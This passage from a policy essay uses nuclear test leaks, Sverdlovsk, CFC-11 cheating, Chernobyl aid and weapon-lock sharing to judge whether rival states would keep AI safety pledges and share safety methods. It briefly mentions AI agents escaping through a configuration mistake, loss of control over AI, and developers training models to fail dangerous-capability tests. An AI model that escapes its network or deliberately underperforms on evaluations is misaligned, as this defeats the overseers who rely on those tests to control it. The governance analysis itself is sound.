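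Testers could also influence who was harmed. Soviet rules forbade a test when the wind blew toward staff or housing on the test site, and the preferred wind blew toward unpopulated land. A state building AI has a similar choice, because it decides which of its own networks to connect to the system.

The harm to their own people led both governments to bury their bombs more carefully, but they kept testing. A leak usually did limited damage, while each test could improve a weapon. In the RAND model's terms, the harm from the shared danger was small compared with the gain from continuing. The leaks continued until the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States stopped in 1992.

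### An outbreak that changed nothing

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had promised in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 not to develop or keep such weapons. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret weapons programme continued for more than a decade after the accident. The United States asked about the outbreak in 1980, and the U.S. government (1985) publicly repeated its conclusion that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

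### The foam makers of eastern China

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. One of these chemicals, CFC-11, was widely used to make insulating foam. All countries had to stop producing it by 2010, with a few minor exemptions, and China reported that it had stopped in 2007.

In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that CFC-11 was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. They estimated that annual worldwide emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators couldn't plausibly explain such a sudden rise, and the measurements suggested that somebody in eastern Asia was making the gas again.

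Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source in 2019 using readings from one South Korean island and one Japanese island. Winds from eastern China brought bursts of CFC-11, and the researchers used a weather model to estimate how much had been emitted and where. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. It accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide rise. The researchers could not tell where the rest came from, because much of the world has no monitoring station close enough.

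The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile approached Chinese foam companies. Eighteen of them, in ten provinces, admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese officials doubted that illegal production could be large enough to explain the measurements, but they inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants.

Emissions then fell quickly. Eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than its yearly average before the cheating began, and worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement stopped the cheating. Damage to the ozone layer had not deterred the foam makers, because a factory owner kept all the savings from the cheaper chemical and suffered about one eight-billionth of the harm. An AI company would also bear only part of the loss its country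 would suffer in a catastrophe, though the gap would be less extreme.

The case is encouraging about governments because, once the evidence was public, Beijing had little to gain from protecting a few foam makers and could have damaged its reputation by doing so. But a government that had secretly ordered its laboratories to skip AI safety tests would itself be the cheater, so its rival could not rely on it to shut those laboratories down.

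### Chernobyl and the price of aid

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 involved no pledge between rivals, but it shows how a state may keep using a technology after learning that it is dangerous. The reactor had a design flaw that could make its power surge briefly when operators inserted the control rods to shut it down. Soviet engineers had seen this effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Lithuania, but they did not correct the flaw at Chernobyl or make sure that the operators understood it.

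The Soviet Union suffered most of the damage from the 1986 Chernobyl accident and had to evacuate more than 100,000 people that year. Outsiders learned of the accident two days later, when workers at a Swedish power station found radioactive dust on a colleague's shoes, and Moscow made its first announcement that evening. The Soviet government kept its other reactors of this type open but modified them, adding material that absorbs neutrons and making the shutdown system faster. Chernobyl's last working reactor did not shut down until December 2000.

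Western governments had good reason to make the remaining reactors safer, since another accident could have spread fallout across Europe. In 1993, after the G7 agreed on a programme of help, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development opened a fund for urgent repairs. The donors did not want their money to keep the worst reactors running, so they asked for closures in return. Bulgaria accepted a grant and was supposed to shut two reactors by 1997, but kept them running until the end of 2002. Lithuania agreed to limit the working lives of its Ignalina reactors by not replacing a part that wore out with age. It shut them in 2004 and 2009, as a condition of joining the European Union.

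The repairs made an accident less likely in any given year, but they also weakened the case for early closure. Someone deciding whether to help a rival with AI safety would face the same problem and could not offer the prospect of EU membership in return.

### How AI differs from these cases

The table compares the cases with a loss of control over AI.

| Case | Severity | Speed | How outsiders found out | Who bore the harm |
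|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks from nuclear tests | Usually small doses, sometimes serious near the test | Minutes to days | Air samples from abroad | People nearby, then anyone downwind |
| Sverdlovsk | At least 66 deaths | Days to weeks | Rumours and intelligence, with proof years later | Local people |
| CFC-11 | Slower recovery of the ozone layer | Years to decades | Air samples from abroad | Everyone |
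| Chernobyl | Dozens of early deaths, later cancers, large evacuations | Hours for the accident, decades for the cancers | Radioactivity in Sweden | Mostly the Soviet Union, partly the rest of Europe |
| Loss of control over AI | From a research delay to, possibly, extinction | Possibly hours, or too slow to notice | No dependable signal from abroad | Uncertain, and perhaps both countries |

None of the earlier dangers threatened to destroy the state that caused it, so these cases cannot refute the claim that a government would hold back if it believed a catastrophe could destroy the state. But they do suggest that smaller dangers would not restrain governments much. The Soviet Union accepted repeated leaks, and it continued its biological weapons program after an accident killed dozens of people in one of its own cities.

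How easily other states can detect cheating matters at least as much as how severe the danger is. The atmosphere carried radioactive particles and CFC-11 to instruments in other countries, and nobody could prevent it. A developer who skips a safety test releases nothing that a foreign instrument could detect. If an accident followed, a rival might notice strange activity on its networks, as Hugging Face did, but by then the danger would already be real.

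The speed of AI development adds to this difficulty. Scientists took about six years to expose the CFC-11 cheating, and the ozone layer could still recover because the damage depended mainly on total emissions over many years. A state that discovered a rival's untested AI six years late might find that the rival had already won the race or lost control of the AI.

The cheaters also had different things to gain. Foam makers wanted cheaper ingredients, which China could easily give up. Nuclear testers wanted better weapons and kept testing until they no longer wanted to. A government that expects AI to determine its position in the world for decades is much more like the nuclear testers.

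### Helping a rival to be safe

A state can sometimes reduce the danger from a rival's technology by sharing its own safety knowledge. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. American officials worried that a Soviet officer might launch a weapon without permission, so they wanted Moscow to adopt the idea too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The United States gave up almost nothing by sharing the idea, but it is uncertain how much the speech influenced later Soviet designs.

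Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied decisions like this in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that how hard it is to help a rival depends on the technology. A government can share a simple idea in a speech. More complex safety systems rely on practical knowledge that engineers can pass on only by working together, often on details close to the weapon's design. This makes governments more afraid of giving away secrets, and the help is likely to work only if the scientists on both sides already know and trust one another.

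After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories built that sort of relationship and worked together to protect nuclear materials. Cooperation with China was more limited. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when the two countries resumed scientific contact in the 1970s, China had come late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, and was eager to learn. In the 1990s the United States decided not to give China the technology for weapon locks, and accusations of Chinese spying ended most contact between the weapons laboratories by 1999.

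In 2016, the two countries opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, though experts from both sides met there unofficially in July 2026. Both governments still have an interest in keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, so the shared danger evidently did not protect their cooperation from their wider rivalry.

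### Which AI safety methods could rivals share?

The risks of sharing AI safety research depend heavily on which research a state shares. A shared method might make the rival's AI more capable, reveal secrets about the state's own systems, or give one side a chance to sabotage the other.

Lessons from accidents are probably the easiest to share. Anthropic could warn other developers about the configuration mistake behind its incidents without telling them how to build a better model. Such a warning is simple, like McNaughton's speech, and the other side can act on it without trusting the sender. But a detailed report of how agents escaped could also help someone attack the same kind of network.

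Tools for checking compliance are another good candidate, because a pledge needs them and neither side would trust a tool the other had built alone. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. Engineers from both sides could similarly design a way to prove that an AI developer had run a test on a particular model, and each side could inspect the design for hidden weaknesses.

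Sharing tests for dangerous abilities needs more care, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains knowledge that a weapon maker would want. A developer who knows the exact questions could also train a model to fail them. The two sides could instead share the general method and keep their own questions secret.

Training methods that make a model follow instructions are the riskiest to share because they also make it more useful. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to align AI with what people want, and it then helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. A more reliable AI system would also be valuable to a rival's army.

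The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus drew a hopeful comparison with aircraft manufacturers, which compete for customers but share safety information. The comparison suits accident reports well but is weaker for methods that improve the AI itself, because a rival state with better AI could be a military threat, unlike an airline that buys from a rival manufacturer.

### Would sharing help the state that keeps its word?

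In the running example, a state that complies while its rival cheats gets a payoff of 10 when the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If the complying state has shared a safeguard so easy to use that even a cheating rival adopts it, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent and the complying state's payoff rises to 24.

The safeguard also makes cheating safer for the rival. A lone cheater's payoff rises from 50 to 64, above the 60 it gets from mutual compliance, so a rival that had kept its pledge out of fear would now break it. Sharing the safeguard may still be worthwhile, because a breach now lowers the complying state's payoff by 36 instead of 50. If the rival was already 50 percent likely to cheat, the complying state gains from sharing unless that chance rises above about 69 percent. If the rival had been almost certain to comply, sharing would probably be a mistake.

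A shared method could also speed up the rival. Suppose it reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 10 percent, which is worth 10 to a complying state whose rival cheats. If it also raises the cheater's chance of reaching AGI first from 75 to 87.5 percent, the complying state loses the 10 it gained.

If both countries could run the same pledged tests in less time, a complying state would fall less far behind, which would avoid much of this problem. Suppose its chance of beating a cheater rose from 25 to 35 percent. Its positional loss and the rival's gain from cheating would both fall from 20 to 12. Because skipping the tests would be as dangerous as before, the required trust would then drop from 67 to 40 percent.

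Bessent's plan for China and the United States to share testing methods could therefore help more than exchanging safeguards that protect a developer who skips the tests. The plan would help most if the methods save time, and least if developers in both countries use them only to learn which tests a model has to pass.
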